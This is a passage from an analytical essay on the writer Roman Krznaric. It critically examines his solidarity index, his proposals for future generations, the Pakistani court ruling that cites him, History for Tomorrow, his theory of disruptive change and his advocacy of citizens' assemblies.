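- Economic: wealth inequality, the current account balance, and net savings adjusted for things such as the depletion of resources.
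- Social: pupils per primary teacher, child mortality compared with what a country's income would predict, and the birth rate.

McQuilkin averages the indicators within each group and then takes the geometric mean of the three group scores, so good scores in two groups can't fully make up for a terrible score in the third. Scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43. A tenth indicator penalizes fossil fuel production. McQuilkin divides a country's score on it by 100, raises the result to the power of 0.1 and multiplies the geometric mean by that, so a country scoring 50 loses about 7% of its total.

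In openDemocracy's *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*, Krznaric describes how he and McQuilkin compared the scores of 122 countries with their ratings on the V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index. Experts assess elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive for the V-Dem index. Krznaric and McQuilkin split both scales at the midpoint.

| 2019 index | Democracies | Autocracies |
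|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 60 | 62 |
| Average solidarity score | 60 | 42 |
| Share on the long-term side | 75% | 37% |
| Places in the top 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Places in the bottom 25 | 4 | 21 |

These figures are good evidence against the claim that autocracies in general look further ahead. They are weaker evidence against China and Singapore, the two countries that admirers of autocracy usually cite. Krznaric presents China's 25th place and Singapore's 41st as disappointing, and his published table stops at 24th. But China ranked in roughly the top fifth, ahead of Norway (26th), Germany (28th), Britain (45th) and the United States (62nd).

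A correlation also cannot show that democracy makes governments more far-sighted. Rich countries are more likely to be democracies and can also afford more teachers, and the highest scores cluster in Europe, where countries have many other things in common. Researchers would need to compare countries with similar incomes and histories, or follow countries for decades as they became more or less democratic. McQuilkin proposed to measure solidarity first and look for its causes afterwards.

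The index also depends on debatable choices, such as giving full marks to a birth rate of 1.8 children per woman. It measures solidarity within countries, so a nation can score well on some indicators at the expense of people elsewhere, as its website acknowledges. This weakens its use in an argument about colonialism. Krznaric's data also suggest that countries with more representative democracy, as rated by V-Dem, do better, though he told Darmody he considers that system defunct. The data cannot show whether the participatory system he prefers would improve on it.

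### Giving future people a voice

In *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?* (2020), Krznaric calls the neglect of future citizens a design flaw in democracy, regardless of how a country organises its elections. One remedy he supports is an official guardian, such as Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, who examines the effects of policy up to thirty years ahead. He backs a campaign for a similar commissioner for the whole United Kingdom. Jones (2020), in *Book Review*, points out that the Welsh commissioner cannot enact or strike down policies.

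Krznaric would go further and replace the House of Lords with a House of the Future, modelled on citizens' assemblies. He also wants to give legal rights to future people and to parts of the natural world such as rivers, and to give cities more power. Krznaric notes that when Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement, 279 American mayors said they would stick to it. His economic proposals, according to Jones, include taxing share trades based on how long the investor held the shares and abolishing quarterly reporting.

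Krznaric has come closest to answering his question about empathy with Future Design, a Japanese method of local planning. Organisers divide residents into two groups. One speaks for the present, while the other puts on ceremonial robes and speaks as residents of 2060. He reports that the second group regularly proposes more radical plans. In one study, people speaking for the present refused to pay higher water rates for better pipes, but those speaking for 2060 agreed.

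However, the organisers had asked the second group to take the side of residents in 2060, so the group's choice is not very surprising. It is also easier to agree to a higher bill in a workshop than to pay it. The method is still useful because, unlike an ordinary consultation, it gives someone the job of arguing for later residents.

### The Supreme Court of Pakistan

The only known judgment that cites *The Good Ancestor* is the Supreme Court of Pakistan's *D. G. Khan Cement Company Ltd. Versus Government of Punjab* (2021), though some accounts of Krznaric's career describe the book as a basis for court rulings. In 2018 the government of Punjab banned building or expanding cement plants in 979 square kilometres of the Salt Range, after its consultants found that the water table had fallen by an average of 64 feet. A company with a plant in the area challenged the ban and lost.

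Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah cites Krznaric twice, both times in paragraph 19 of a twenty-paragraph judgment. He footnotes the book after asking how future generations will look back on us and what legacy we leave them, and Krznaric's TED talk after a passage on caring for the planet that will take care of our offspring.

Shah cites Krznaric in two footnotes but took more from him than that. He writes of the need to "decolonize our future generations from the wrath of climate change". He attributes his explanation of how other species have survived to the biomimicry specialist Janine Benyus, and it matches almost word for word the one in the journalist Huw Morris's interview with Krznaric.

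But the court upheld the ban for other reasons. A 1963 ordinance on industrial planning allowed it, and the consultants' study gave the government reasonable grounds. The court also relied on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delay when there is a threat of serious environmental damage. The company would very probably have lost even if Krznaric had never written the book. He supplied language for the court's broader statement that its decisions "also adjudicate upon the rights of the future generations", which lawyers may find useful where existing law is less clear.

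### Talks, a documentary and two memberships

Krznaric's seven-minute TED talk, *How to be a good ancestor*, comes from TED's 2020 Countdown event on climate change. He says it had more than half a million views in its first 48 hours. He also spoke to government ministers, climate campaigners, schoolchildren and Google staff. At one event he suggested that online shops add a "Buy Later" button, with options such as waiting a year or borrowing from a friend. Someone in the audience set up a website to develop the idea.

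The Dutch broadcaster VPRO devoted an episode of its documentary series *Tegenlicht* to Krznaric and the time rebels. Duurzaamnieuws' *VPRO Tegenlicht Time Rebels* describes the episode's theme as a fragmented movement that he sees beginning to form.

Krznaric is a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation and gave the talk *Becoming a Better Ancestor* for it in 2020. He and the foundation's London group helped re-chalk the White Horse of Uffington, a figure about 3,000 years old that would disappear under weeds if people stopped maintaining it. He told FUTURES Podcast that he valued this kind of maintenance but not the maintenance of political regimes or the fossil fuel industry.

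He is also a member of the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, and joined the Transformational Economics Commission of the related Earth4All project. In Earth4All's *Decolonising future generations through long-term thinking*, he says the project should hold the Global North accountable for its historically high carbon emissions. He doesn't say which of the commission's proposals, if any, were his.

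By September 2024 the podcast EU Scream (2024) was describing his thinking as part of a push to make governments take a much longer view. Ursula von der Leyen was then considering a European Commission portfolio for intergenerational fairness. No new statement or project by Krznaric specifically about future generations is known from 2025 or 2026.

### The living poor and the missing politics

In a 2021 Resilience article also titled "The Good Ancestor", Elizabeth Anker objected that wealthy people, besides stealing from the future, have long been taking from their poor contemporaries, some of whom have already lost homes to the sea. She also found the book Eurocentric because its symbol for legacy is a gravestone with a cross and Krznaric discusses reverence for the Earth without mentioning that pagan religions already practise it. Even so, she called it "the best book of all" because it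 had provoked her into thinking and writing.

Krznaric had addressed the first objection before she made it. He told Darmody that long-term thinking can look like a privilege, and that his father, who came to Australia as a refugee from Poland, was just trying to live. But he argued that people with little power often think further ahead than the rich, and cited Native American and Māori traditions and the anti-racist movement. He later told Earth4All that people in the Global South were already experiencing the effects of the colonised future.

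Krznaric is right that concern for descendants is not confined to the rich, but present and future claims can still conflict. A government with a limited budget may have to choose between housing refugees this year and building sea defences for 2080, and the refugees' concern for their grandchildren won't settle how to divide the money.

Duncan Green of Oxfam credits Krznaric's *How Change Happens* with getting him to think about change as a process, but he complained that *The Good Ancestor* lacked a theory of how change would come about. Green wrote that Krznaric finds countries that combine democracy with long-term policies but doesn't investigate how they managed it, moving on to his own proposals and a few small experiments. Green also asked who the "we" in the book were, how they would take power, and what would happen if they disagreed about how to be good ancestors.

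The historical examples have a similar weakness, because cathedrals and sewers that still stand are easier to find than long projects that ran out of money or served nobody. Krznaric acknowledges that some long projects were harmful, but readers can learn little from his successes about how likely a new project is to succeed. A reviewer of *The Wonderbox* had already accused him of choosing historical figures to suit his conclusions.

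Krznaric has said that rapid social change needs disruption from below, by movements such as Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion. He also expects it to take time, citing the more than fifty years British women campaigned to get the vote. This partly answers Green by identifying who might apply the pressure, but it doesn't explain how a House of the Future would win approval from the Parliament whose upper chamber it would replace. Jones worried that the book would mainly reach people who already agreed with it, and advised readers to buy a second copy for someone who didn't.

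### Krznaric and longtermism

Krznaric often calls his subject "long-termism", which can be confused with the position that the philosopher William MacAskill defends in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Plant's review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* (2023), defines MacAskill's longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". The review gives three premises for this view: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better.

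Krznaric plainly accepts all three. In the notes to its interview with him, EU Scream raised the question of how to keep concern for future generations separate from longtermism. There is no known published statement in which Krznaric distinguishes his view from MacAskill's, so the differences have to be inferred from what each man recommends.

MacAskill wants to reduce the risk of premature extinction, strengthen liberal institutions so that moral progress can continue, and expand research on longtermism. Krznaric wants economies to stop pursuing growth and stay within the planet's limits, and he would put off settling Mars until people have learned to live within those limits. They also think on different time scales. MacAskill's book is subtitled *A million-year view*, whereas Krznaric told Earth4All that "you don't need to project 100 or 300 years ahead". He suggests starting with a child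 one knows and the air and water that child will need, then extending the same concern to strangers.

The two approaches could disagree about, for example, an expensive technology that slightly lowered the risk of extinction but used up resources that people will need in the next century. A longtermist might accept that trade-off because so many lives could follow, while Krznaric's goal of one-planet thriving would count against it. Yet his own figure of seven trillion future people lends itself to the longtermist's calculation, because if numbers on that scale matter, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is very valuable. Krznaric uses the figure to ask what the living are doing for those people, and leaves open how far their number should determine the answer.

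## History for Tomorrow and his work since 2024

After explaining in *The Good Ancestor* why people should care about future generations, Krznaric searched the past for ways to solve the problems they would inherit. In TEDxLondon's *How history unlocks climate solutions for today*, he traces the idea to a TED conference in Edinburgh, where he heard Shell's head, Ben van Beurden, say that the company couldn't give up oil and gas too quickly because jobs and customers depended on them. Krznaric had come across this argument before. In the 1820s, the owners of Caribbean sugar plantations admitted that slavery was morally questionable but warned that ending it quickly could wreck the British economy.

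Krznaric published *History for Tomorrow: Inspiration from the Past for the Future of Humanity* in July 2024. The 2025 paperback has a different subtitle, *How the Past Can Inspire Our Future*. In the book, he takes ten present-day problems and looks for people who dealt with similar ones, mostly in the last thousand years. He also applied history to present-day problems in *The Wonderbox*, but here he advises movements and communities instead of individuals.

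### Choosing the cases

Krznaric told Roell that he took his ten problems from academic writing on the collapse of civilisations and on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. He then looked for historical episodes that were relevant to each problem, offered inspiration as well as warnings, and, as far as possible, involved change "from below". He calls this method "systematic cherry picking". He went back only to about the year 1000 because there is less evidence about ordinary people before then.

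An Australian blogger's review, Resident Judge's *'History for Tomorrow' by Roman Krznaric* (2025), goes through the chapters in order. The cases include:

| Present problem | Past cases |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | The end of slavery in the British Caribbean |
| Intolerance | Muslim Spain, Ghana after independence, Singapore's housing quotas |
| Overconsumption | Japan from 1603 to 1868, wartime rationing |
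| Social media | The printing press, London coffee houses |
| Water shortages | Valencia's water court, irrigation in Qing China |
| Loss of faith in democracy | Ancient Athens, the West African city of Djenné-Djeno |
| Genetic engineering | The eugenics movement, the campaign against polio |
| Inequality | Kerala, Finland |
| Artificial intelligence | Early financial capitalism, co-operatives |
| Civilisational breakdown | Responses to wars, disasters and revolutions |

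Krznaric applies his rules loosely. Athenian democracy ended more than a thousand years before his starting date, and governments imposed the Singapore quotas and wartime rationing. In eighteenth-century Edo, now Tokyo, a million people reused or recycled almost everything, from candle wax to human waste, but partly because Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade and rationed timber.

### Valencia's water court

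The Tribunal of Waters fits the rules much better. Every Thursday at noon, eight farmers dressed in black sit in a circle outside Valencia's cathedral and settle disputes over irrigation. Canals carry the water from the river Turia to the plain around the city. According to the UN's food agency, the FAO, the farmers along each canal elect one of the judges, known as syndics. After a public hearing, the tribunal may fine a farmer who takes more than the agreed share or neglects a section of canal.

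The court's age is uncertain. The Water Tribunal of Valencia's *History* dates it to the period of Muslim rule, most likely the Caliphate of Córdoba, which ended in 1031. In The Guardian's *How Will We Solve The World's Water Wars?*, Krznaric calls its origins a mystery. He says that Christian conquerors adopted the existing water rules in 1238 and that regular meetings outside the cathedral were well established by the fifteenth century. He still credits the court with a thousand years of communal government, which is possible but goes beyond the evidence he gives.

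He acknowledges that hired guards stop people stealing water and that the farmers elected no woman until 2011. But he sees its long survival as a sign of success, as did Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on "the commons", resources that a community shares and manages. Ostrom found that communities could avoid exhausting a shared resource by making and enforcing their own rules, although many people had assumed that exhaustion was inevitable. Valencia was one of her examples.

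Krznaric concludes that Britain, where private companies supply the water and have put sewage into the rivers, should consider community management, or at least give local people seats on company boards. He would also add a citizens' assembly to the commission that manages the Danube basin for 81 million people in 19 countries. He quotes the Palestinian hydrologist Abdelrahman Al Tamimi, who suggested adapting the court to reduce tensions between Israelis, Palestinians and Jordanians.

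The court shows that farmers can share scarce water for centuries without a company or a ministry in charge. The British proposal is less convincing. Valencia's farmers live near each other, depend on the same canals and can notice when a neighbour takes too much. A household in Leeds can't see what its water company discharges, and the remedy involves expensive pipes and treatment works. One seat on a board would give local people a say but not the mutual supervision that makes the court work.

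The court has also needed the state's permission. By the court's account, neither the centralising Bourbon kings nor the liberal parliament of 1812 reduced its jurisdiction, and according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Drink in History at the World's Oldest Court*, the Spanish Constitution of 1978 protects it. In the Jordan valley, the parties disagree about who should govern the land, so nobody has the settled authority to recognise such a court.

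### Financial capitalism and artificial intelligence

One of the book's ten chapters is about AI. Krznaric told Roell that AI might seem too modern for history to offer guidance, but the historian John Tosh's *Why History Matters* prompted him to look for an appropriate analogy. He asked whether people had ever created large systems that could get out of control. His answer was the financial capitalism of the early seventeenth-century Netherlands, which had a stock exchange, public companies and marine insurance, and soon suffered crashes. (Italian merchants had insured cargoes since the fourteenth century, but the Dutch combined insurance with a market in company shares.)

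The chapter also covers John Law, a Scottish financier who reorganised France's finances in the 1710s. Law linked the country's paper money to shares in a trading company, so when the share price collapsed in 1720, the currency collapsed too. Krznaric has this kind of contagion in mind when he compares finance with AI. Both are made by people and neither is sentient. As Resident Judge summarises his argument, both grow into vast, complex systems in which a problem in one area spills over into others. With AI, he worries about fake information, mass unemployment and military use.

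He looks for remedies in co-operatives and mutual aid societies, which spread ownership among workers or members. He admits that breaking up the current ownership of the AI industry would be difficult.

The analogy works well for harm that nobody intends. A bank or an AI company can gain by expanding while other people carry much of the risk, and each firm's decision can look sensible while the whole system becomes fragile. The analogy works less well for control. Traders and bankers ran the Dutch markets, and a government could order them to stop. An AI system can plan and act without a person approving each step, so part of the problem is the technical one of getting it to do what its makers intend. A co-operative that owned such a system would face the same problem.

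Even for finance, co-operatives are an odd remedy. They gave many people cheaper food and fairer loans but did little to prevent stock market crashes. Central banks, deposit insurance and disclosure rules did more, and governments introduced many of these after a disaster. Krznaric's comparison therefore supports state regulation, which he plays down because he prefers change from below. The comparison is also worrying because societies learned to regulate finance by recovering from repeated crashes, while the literature on existential risk is about disasters from which they may not recover.

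His later remarks on AI are brief. In *Lessons From History for a Better Future*, a talk he recorded in October 2024, Krznaric (2024) said that humanity was on a path towards "ecological and technological self-termination". Early in 2025 he told TEDxLondon that governments had asked citizens' assemblies to consider subjects including the risks of AI, and that big technology companies did not have to dominate everything. No fuller statement by him on AI is known from 2025 or 2026.

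### The disruption nexus

In *The disruption nexus*, an *Aeon* magazine essay based on the new book, Krznaric offers the theory of change that Duncan Green had found missing from *The Good Ancestor*. He used to think that enough climate disasters in a short time would force governments to act, but decided he was wrong because most crises change very little.

He finds that governments have usually made rapid, radical changes in four situations. One is war. After Pearl Harbor, the United States banned the manufacture of private cars and eventually raised its top income tax rate to 94%. Another is disaster. The Dutch began a huge system of flood defences only after the sea killed almost 2,000 people in 1953, although engineers had warned them for years. A third is revolution. In 1961, Cuba's new government cut illiteracy from 24% to 4% within a year. Climate change fits none of these three,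 because it has no external enemy, it hasn't followed a revolution, and governments need to act before the worst damage occurs.

In KSJD's *How big a crisis has to be to provoke radical social change* (2024), Krznaric describes disruption as a triangle whose corners must all be present at once: a crisis, disruptive movements and powerful ideas. Movements make a crisis harder to ignore, the crisis makes new ideas relevant, and the ideas inspire the movements. In Finland, for example, a general strike against Russian rule in 1905 created the crisis. Working women then held more than 200 protests for the right to vote and stand for office, and won both in 1906.

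His main example is the end of British slavery. By 1831, decades of pamphlets and public meetings had failed to defeat the slave owners' lobby. That year more than 20,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled and burned over 200 plantations. Troops crushed the revolt, but it persuaded many in the British establishment that they might lose the colony if they didn't grant emancipation. Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833.

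Krznaric had earlier used the same campaign as his main evidence for the power of empathy. Both explanations may be partly true, but the lesson he draws has changed greatly, from winning the public's sympathy to making the government afraid. Abolition had other causes too. The Reform Act of 1832 weakened the slave owners in Parliament, and the 1833 settlement compensated them and made former slaves keep working for several years as "apprentices". Resident Judge draws a less inspiring lesson for campaigners against fossil fuels, that it may be necessary to buy out the industry.

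Krznaric uses the 2008 financial crash to show what happens when ideas are missing. He argues that there was a crisis and a movement, Occupy, but no unifying economic programme, so the banks secured a bailout and the old system survived. But governments rescued the banks in the autumn of 2008, and Occupy did not begin until September 2011, so the movement was also missing when the decisions mattered most.

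Krznaric says the model is not a law of history. The American peace movement couldn't stop the Vietnam War in the late 1960s, and the Depression of the 1930s helped fascists as well as social democrats. He claims only that change is most likely when all three ingredients are present. To support even that, he would need to compare how often change followed two ingredients with how often it followed all three, but he gives only a handful of cases that he chose himself. The model is more useful as a checklist for campaigners, who can use it to see which ingredient they have neglected.

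Krznaric also relies on the "radical flank effect", in which a radical group makes moderates with similar aims look reasonable by comparison. He told TEDxLondon that the Black Panthers and Malcolm X did this for Martin Luther King, and that Extinction Rebellion does it for groups such as Friends of the Earth. He has lain in the road outside Parliament at a climate protest. But the Jamaican rebels mattered mainly because they threatened British control of the island, rather than because they made others look moderate, and a blocked road in London is a much smaller threat. Krznaric says there is good evidence that today's radicals win over more people than they put off, but he doesn't name a study in the interview.

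### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence on a public question and recommend or decide what to do. Krznaric counts more than 300 in Europe over about ten years. Organisers typically select around a hundred people and balance the group by sex, age and ethnic background. Krznaric wants assemblies to have real power instead of their usual advisory role.

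Krznaric argues that the founders of modern representative government designed it to keep ordinary people out. Members of citizens' assemblies, unlike politicians, do not have to seek re-election, and he says they tend to propose bolder climate policies. He also thinks being heard would make people less likely to turn to the far right.

Krznaric also cites historical precedents to show that elections are not the only way to run a democracy. When British colonial forces looked for the kings of the Igbo, in what is now Nigeria, they found villages where men and women made most decisions by consensus. Athens filled its Council of 500 by lot, though only from male citizens. Krznaric compares this council to a parliament, but it mainly prepared business for a larger assembly where any male citizen could vote. Similarly, a citizens' assembly in Ireland considered abortion before the whole electorate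 decided the question in a 2018 referendum. This is a more modest role than Krznaric wants for assemblies, but it is easier to defend to people the lottery did not select.

Peter McPhee, a historian of the French Revolution, pressed Krznaric hardest on this subject in *Does History Have Lessons for the Future?* He calls the dismissal of representative democracy in *History for Tomorrow* the book's most arresting and controversial feature, and complains that Krznaric doesn't dwell on assemblies that reached the "wrong" conclusions. After the *gilets jaunes* protests of 2018 and 2019, Emmanuel Macron organised meetings across France that, in McPhee's view, became "pointless talkfests" where people demanded lower taxes, higher social security payments and cheaper petrol. In regional Queensland, local assemblies were opposing renewable energy projects as ugly intrusions on farmland.

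Krznaric has a partial answer to the French example. Most of Macron's meetings were open to anyone who turned up, while members of a proper assembly are chosen by lot and spend weeks hearing evidence. A later French climate assembly, which did use a lottery, proposed making the destruction of ecosystems a crime. The Queensland example is harder for him to answer because if assemblies had binding power, some would use it to block wind farms. He would then have to accept that or admit that he supports assemblies mainly because he expects them to agree with him.

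The Irish assembly on biodiversity raises the same doubt. According to McPhee, Krznaric was deeply impressed by how its hundred or so members reached radical, well-informed conclusions, with which he agreed, but he had also played a major part in briefing them. His involvement doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but it means he was judging an experiment he had taken part in. It also shows that whoever chooses the speakers has considerable influence over an assembly. Resident Judge says Krznaric ended up rather disenchanted with the process. Both accounts could be accurate if he admired the discussions but was disappointed by how little power the members had.

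McPhee also asks which decisions suit a local assembly and which need an elected national body. The question is pressing because national governments carried out the American war effort and the Dutch flood defences, both of which Krznaric uses as examples.

### Breadth and selectivity

Despite these criticisms, McPhee liked the book. He found the breadth of its research "startling" and Krznaric's grasp of his examples detailed and mostly convincing. He thought it better than other sweeping histories, which often fail because they oversimplify, but still found many of its examples too selective or questionable to be fully convincing. The book's page on Krznaric's website quotes "startling" and "fascinating and thought-provoking" from the review but omits the criticisms in the same sentences.

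In one of those criticisms, McPhee says that Krznaric attributes Finland's equality, especially in education, solely to women's strong role in politics and fails to mention the forests and minerals behind the country's wealth. A single cause is certainly not enough, but natural resources better explain how Finland could afford good schools than why it shared them so widely. Guatemala also has fertile land, but a few families owned most of it, as Krznaric knew from years of studying them.

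McPhee also says that Krznaric is wrong to claim that the American and French revolutionaries were determined "to filter out the voice of the demos". Most of them were wary of unlimited democracy and wanted upper houses based on property, but between 1792 and 1795 the French Republic had a single chamber and votes for all men. Krznaric omits this, which is a real gap in a chapter about lost forms of democracy. But the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because an upper house based on property is a filter, and even in 1792 French voters chose electors, who then chose the deputies.

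Krznaric answers the general charge of selectivity in the book itself, writing that all history is selective and that "what matters is being clear about the approach". He made the same point to Roell, adding that economists also choose what to measure, where and over what period. Resident Judge credits him for using his notes to cite works that disagree with him.

This openness lets readers see what he left out, but it can't correct a mistaken explanation of a case he included, such as Finland's. It also doesn't supply the failed projects that were already missing from *The Good Ancestor*. Krznaric cites Ostrom as proof that researchers can find patterns in history. She did find them, but she compared shared resources that lasted with others that broke down.

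The method is more convincing when he wants only to show that something is possible. He distinguishes optimism, the belief that things will turn out well, from "radical hope", which means acting on one's values even when the chances are slim. One real case is enough to support that kind of hope. Edo shows that a city of a million people can waste very little, though not how to persuade a free and prosperous city to do the same.

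### Oxford and later work

Krznaric is a senior research fellow at Oxford's Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing. *Eudaimonia* is Aristotle's word for a life that goes well, not just a pleasant one. Linacre College's *Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing* describes an interdisciplinary centre with a special focus on the human brain. The neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach directs it, and the Carlsberg and Pettit foundations fund it. It works with Oxford's psychiatry department and a centre for music and the brain at Aarhus in Denmark. No public description of Krznaric's duties there is known. Oxford Talks' *Dr Roman Krznaric* lists one lecture, on becoming a good ancestor, that he gave in the centre's series in November 2022.

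Since the book came out, he has mostly presented its ideas to new audiences. He has lectured at the Royal Society of Arts and the DLD technology conference in Munich, and gave a joint talk with the economist Kate Raworth for the Long Now Foundation. In *Lessons From History for a Better Future*, a talk TED released in March 2025, he proposed that governments set up "backsight" units to study past public policy alongside their foresight units. This is one of his most practical suggestions, since a ministry could try it cheaply and would have reason to study its failures too.

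He also chairs the board of the Empathy Museum. Early in 2025 he told TEDxLondon that the museum planned to take its giant shoebox to the COP30 climate conference in Brazil and collect stories from the Amazon, though it is unclear whether the museum went. In late 2026 his website still listed *History for Tomorrow* as his latest book, and he had not announced another.
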